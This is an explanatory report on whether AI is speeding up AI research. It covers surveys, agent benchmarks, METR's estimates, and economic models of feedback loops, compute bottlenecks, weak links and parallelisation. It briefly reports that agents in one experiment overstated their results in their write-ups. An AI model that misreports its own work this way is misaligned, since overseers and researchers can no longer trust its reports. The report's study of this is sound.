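Surveys do not establish how much AI speeds up technical work. The fourfold figure was the median answer of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and threefold in its speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reports that more programmers now refuse to take part in a newer experiment because they don't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low.

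OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices. These figures measure inputs to research rather than its output, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than they do. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work.

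### Research with and without a score

Agents do best when they can test each attempt against a fixed measure. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up.

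Agents have also run a whole project when they had a score to improve. The problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

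Evidence on research judgement is more limited. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a choice that led the work astray, and asked models what to do next. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic deliberately picked poor human decisions, the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

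Inventing a new method has proved much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups.

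*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports early evidence from two case studies that supports the same conclusion. It argues that the benchmarks on which agents have done well cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to check.

One training method and two case studies are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But they concern open-ended research, which AI would have to do for the loop to run without people. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental, and that people can steer far more work than before if they only set directions. This is a good argument that AI speeds up research, but not that the acceleration sustains itself.

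### Has progress sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

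The result depends on the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of treating the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies gives 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

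A doubled pace would be a large effect, but it would not show that the exponent is above 1. Coding agents may have raised the pace k once, after which growth would continue at the new rate. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time companies turned to models trained to reason step by step. Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code then. A company would have to hold its staff and chips fixed to test the feedback itself, but AI companies have kept adding both.

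## Joined loops and scarce inputs: chips, data and the wider economy

If the number of chips is fixed, the estimates put the software loop close to the threshold for accelerating growth. But AI companies keep buying chips, AI helps to design them, and revenue from AI pays for more of them. Including these links in the model can change the result in either direction, because loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when joined, while a shortage of one input can hold back a loop that otherwise looks strong.

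### Two fading loops that accelerate together

Davidson and colleagues treat research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. The smallest such network has two technologies, software S and hardware H:

dS/dt = a·S^(1 − βS)·H^φS and dH/dt = b·H^(1 − βH)·S^φH

The constants a and b set the pace. Each β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find within a field, as in Jones's equation. The spillover φS is the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware gets 1% better, and φH is the percentage by which hardware research speeds up when software gets 1% better.

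Suppose βS is 1, βH is 0.2 and both spillovers are 0.5. Software would grow only linearly if hardware stopped improving. Hardware would keep improving without further progress in software, but its growth rate would fall.

Now follow a 1% improvement in hardware around the loop. It makes software research 0.5% faster, which with βS at 1 eventually leaves software 0.5% better. Better software then makes hardware research 0.25% faster. Because βH is only 0.2, this eventually leaves hardware 1.25% better, which is more than the original gain. In general, the loop multiplies a gain by (φS/βS)·(φH/βH), so growth accelerates if

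φS·φH > βS·βH

Here the left side is 0.25, which is larger than the right side, 0.2. In Hanson's example, tools and science speed each other up with the same spillovers, but both βs are 1, so the left side is smaller than the right.

With more than two technologies, it is easier to put all the elasticities in a table and compute its largest eigenvalue.

| | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
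|---|---|---|
| Software progress speeds up by | 0% | 0.5% |
| Hardware progress speeds up by | 0.5% | 0.8% |

An eigenvalue is the factor by which such a table scales a mix of gains without changing its proportions. If software gets 1% better and hardware 2.08% better, software progress speeds up by 1.04% and hardware progress by 2.16%. Each speedup is 1.04 times the matching improvement, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.04. This number plays the role the elasticity did for a single technology. Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when it is above 1, however many technologies the network contains.

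An eigenvalue of 1.04 gives a very slow acceleration. If hardware starts out growing at 30% a year and software at 14%, both reach infinity after exactly 100 years, and their growth rates take 50 years to double. By then hardware is a billion times better than at the start and software 16,000 times better. Without the spillovers, hardware would have improved about a thousandfold over those 50 years and software about eightfold. The spillovers therefore make a large difference long before the acceleration is detectable in a chart of growth rates.

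Two loops can also join inside software. Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of training models, which yields better models, from the efficiency of running them, which yields more copies. Suppose the loops within training research add up to 0.7 and those within research on running models add up to 0.6. These totals fall short of 1 by 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12. Growth still accelerates if the two loops' effects on each other multiply to more than 0.12, for example 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop through extra copies is weak at present, because agents in METR's speed-run experiments gained much less from extra spending than people did.

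### How much automation is enough

In an economy that uses AI for research and production, effective compute links the loops. Effective compute is the amount of AI work available, and it equals software quality times hardware quality times the number of chips. AI does a share fS of software research, meaning that 1% more effective compute speeds up software research by fS percent. The corresponding shares are fH for hardware research, fA for research on all other technology and fY for the production of goods and services. Each λ is 1, and the economy invests a constant share of its output in chips.

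If effective compute rises by 1%, software eventually gets fS/βS percent better and hardware fH/βH percent better. Output rises by fY percent directly and by a further fA/βA percent through better general technology, and the number of chips rises with output. All these gains increase effective compute again. Growth accelerates if they add up to more than the original 1%:

fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/βA + fY > 1

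For this economy, the sum exceeds 1 exactly when the largest eigenvalue does. With βS = 1 and βH = 0.2, this condition gives the following thresholds if AI does the same share f of the work wherever it is used.

| Where AI does a share f of the work | Sum | Growth accelerates if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f | 100%, so full automation is on the borderline |
| Hardware research | 5f | 20% |
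| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.3f to 8f | about 13% |

The threshold in the last row depends only slightly on βA. It is 12.5% if βA is 1 and 13.7% if βA is 3.1, the estimate for the US economy. Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at 13%.

Hardware counts five times as much as software because Bloom and colleagues found that ideas in chipmaking became harder to find only slowly. The hardware thresholds are therefore very sensitive to one historical estimate, βH = 0.2. If βH were 0.4, hardware research alone would need 40% automation instead of 20%. The estimate already includes whatever chip engineers gained from better computers, so the 20% would have to come on top of those gains.

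In their abstract, Davidson and colleagues also report a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the condition above, fully automating software research contributes exactly 1, and the 5% automation elsewhere adds about a third.

Growth could therefore accelerate even if the return to software research were somewhat below 1, the level it would have to exceed on its own. With 5% automation elsewhere, the return has to exceed only about two thirds. The low end of Tadepalli's interval for that return, 0.45, is still below this threshold.

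The six-year estimate is much less certain than the direction. It is based on AI doing all software research, which experiments on open-ended research suggest it cannot yet do. In smooth equations of this kind, every gain also feeds back immediately, and each β stays constant while technology improves by many orders of magnitude. But a new chip factory takes years to build, so the hardware link would contribute little within six years even if its elasticity were high.

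### Money as part of the loop

A better model brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more training chips, and the chips are used to train a better model. A company can run this economic loop without a research breakthrough because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, it does not depend on better algorithms. Revenue can also pay for data, for the chips on which researchers test ideas, and for running more AI researchers.

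Their condition adds the strengths of these loops to that of the software loop. Suppose the software loop has strength 0.6, 1% more training compute makes a model 1% more capable, and 1% more computing power for research eventually adds 0.5% to capability. If a 1% more capable model raises the company's revenue by 0.2%, the loop through training chips contributes 0.2 and the loop through research computing power contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.9. If revenue rises by 0.3% instead, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates, although nothing about the research has changed.

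The same equations work for a single company or for a whole country, with national output in place of revenue. The effect is clearly under way at AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors fund most of these companies' spending in expectation of future revenue, so this loop depends partly on what investors believe. The effect is hard to find in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

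Spending also cannot outgrow the economy for long. If spending on AI research started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed world output in the fifth year. After that, the number of chips could grow only as fast as the economy grew or chips became cheaper.

Local opposition can slow the loop much earlier. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

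### Left shoes and right shoes

A shop with ten right shoes can sell only ten pairs, whether it has ten left shoes or a thousand. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, so more of one is worthless without more of the other. Blue and black pens are close substitutes for most purposes, so a shop that runs out of blue ones can sell black ones instead.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure where two inputs lie between these extremes. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For left and right shoes, σ is 0, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. At σ = 1, buyers spend the same share of their budget on each input whatever the prices. Above 1, they spend a larger share on the input that gets cheaper.

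For AI research, the two inputs are labour L, human or artificial, and the computing power K on which researchers run experiments. The standard formula, with equal weights, is

research effort = (½·K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table shows what happens to research effort when K stays at 1 and labour multiplies.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
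| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers raises effort only up to a ceiling, even if their number grows without limit. The same kind of ceiling applies when AI improves only one part of a program.

In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, Nordhaus (2017) wrote that the key question for an economic singularity is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

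Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects growth at a company that automates its research but has a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when the return to research λ/β is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research spending, so the return must exceed 2 if that share is half. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates in the long run only if β is negative, and with a negative β a fixed human staff could have produced accelerating growth without any AI.

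A σ below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. If σ is 0.5, λ is 1 and β is 0.72, a sudden abundance of AI researchers doubles both research effort and the growth rate. But research gets harder as software improves, so the growth rate is back to its original level once software is 2.6 times as efficient, and it keeps falling after that.

### Four laboratories and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, in some cases going back to 2014. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, computing and staff are substitutes.

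Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee. Taken at face value, this means a limited supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

But the largest models were growing at the same time, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which measured experiments by the number of near-frontier training runs a company could carry out. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

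Both results come from the same facts. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of it. But full-size experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because models grew faster than computing prices fell, and companies still did not replace these experiments with extra staff. Which of these matters depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, and spending data do not measure this.

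The data are also limited to 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing over time. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant in every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not bias the results, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant.

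The baseline result is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the baseline estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89.

AI could also loosen this bottleneck by extrapolating from small experiments better than people do. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. More efficient algorithms alone would not help in the second model, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the frontier model by the same factor, and companies use the freed compute on both.

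### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to tasks. In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle's other parts worked. Economists call a task a weak link if doing the other tasks better cannot make up for doing it badly.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to a model of the US economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Machines or people can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The gain from switching starts at zero, because the costs are equal at that moment, and then grows because machines at a given task have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have.

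They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. When machines improve only on a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

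In the model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel and simulate it under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth rises for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

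Both simulations contain an accelerating loop, but whether anyone alive today would notice the acceleration depends on how fast automation proceeds. The evidence is weakest on that speed, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and the results preliminary.

Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering can't run an economy, but a criminal could use it to break into a virology laboratory or the financial system.

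### Data, and algorithms that need scale

Like chips and people, data could run short. Cunningham and colleagues quote one researcher's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Removing poor text from pretraining data gives a mostly one-time gain. Companies can probably expand the data for later training more easily, for example by building new practice problems with answers that a computer can check. If AI learns to design good problems of this kind, the loop will produce its own data, and data will stop being a bottleneck. Wider use of AI also generates data, though slowly and not for every skill.

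The evidence that algorithms depend on computing power is stronger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from hundreds of models that new algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

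Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated to 2023 along the trend in computing power among notable models, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

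Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Their finding also contradicts the earlier study, in which allowing for larger algorithmic gains at larger scales made little difference. But that study inferred the effect from published models, while Gundlach and colleagues tested the designs side by side. Cunningham and colleagues consider the side-by-side evidence conclusive on the main point, that past algorithmic progress brought larger gains at larger scales.

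Part of measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from growth in computing power rather than from new ideas. The computing power used for notable models has risen about fourfold a year. If it stopped rising, an old invention such as the transformer would stop becoming more valuable, and measured progress would slow even if researchers had as many new ideas as before. A loop that also adds chips avoids this problem, which is another reason software and hardware may accelerate together when software alone would not.

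In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed number of chips. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, and might find them. This is plausible, since academic groups with few chips already do some such work, but there is no estimate of how much the search would find.

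### How much research fits into a week

More chips and more researchers may still not help if the work has to happen in a certain order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) starts from the observation that two identical factories make twice as many shoes as one, but two identical research teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would.

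Jones's equation allows for some duplicated work through λ. But if doubling the number of researchers makes progress 41% faster, every later doubling does too, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, its productivity would not double within ten minutes, because they would need time to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

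Each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. At any time, the amount of useful research labour is the smaller of the labour available and the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use.

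Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency A. Let the usable amount grow as A^π. When it is the smaller of the two, the exponent in the feedback equation falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + πλ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, there are three outcomes:

- If π is 1 or more, the limit makes no difference in the long run. A tenfold rise in the growth rate still takes 23 months, as in the previous section's example with these values.
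- If π is between 0.72 and 1, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. At π = 0.86, starting from the same growth rate, the tenfold rise takes about 46 months.
- If π is exactly 0.72, growth is exponential. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

Below 0.72, the growth rate falls in this equation. The return to research is about 1.4 in every case, so a return above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration, though a return below 1 still rules it out in this model.

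The limit may not bind at first. Copies of an AI model start out with the same knowledge and can share code and records at once, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large jump in how many researchers can work together. He also thinks AI might speed up research in ways that do not depend on the number of researchers, for example by developing better judgement about what to try. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

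Nobody has measured π. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speed-run, and the same amount of time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. The time has to be fixed because larger groups would otherwise also run into harder problems, which would mix up two causes of diminishing returns.

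### Outrunning the bottleneck

People who expect an explosion often accept these points about weak links but argue that the links will not stay weak for long. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise treats AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

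Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ between research tasks is 0.5, AI can do an unlimited amount of the automated tasks, and people divide their time equally among the rest. If a share u of tasks still needs people, each of those tasks gets 1/u times as much human time as it would if people did every task, and total research output is 1/u² times what people could achieve alone.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Limit on research output |
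|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none |

Each level of automation has a ceiling, which rises as AI takes over more tasks. Growth accelerates if the ceiling rises faster than research gets harder and AI labour grows fast enough to reach it. With β at 0.72 and λ at 1, each doubling of software efficiency makes a further gain of the same percentage about 1.65 times as hard. The ceiling therefore has to rise by more than that factor with each doubling, so u has to fall by more than 22% each time, for example from 50% to below 39% and then to below 30%. AI labour grows fast enough in this example because λ/β is above 1.

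Growth can accelerate without complete automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does every research task, yet growth accelerates in about half of the simulated cases because the human share keeps shrinking. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the human share shrinks too slowly for growth to accelerate.

Anthropic's own figures give a rough idea of the current pace. In the five months to August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, so the remaining share fell by about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. If software efficiency triples every year, the condition above would have required the remaining share to fall by only about 15% over that period. But work that still needs supervision is not fully automated, and companies hand over the easiest tasks first, so the last few percent could take much longer than the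 first 26%.

This reply also works only for bottlenecks in human labour. If research needs full-size experiments and σ between experiments and labour is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a company with a fixed stock of chips would still face a ceiling after AI had taken over every task. It could raise that ceiling by learning more from small experiments or by obtaining more chips, but getting more chips would again mean waiting years for factories and power plants to be built.
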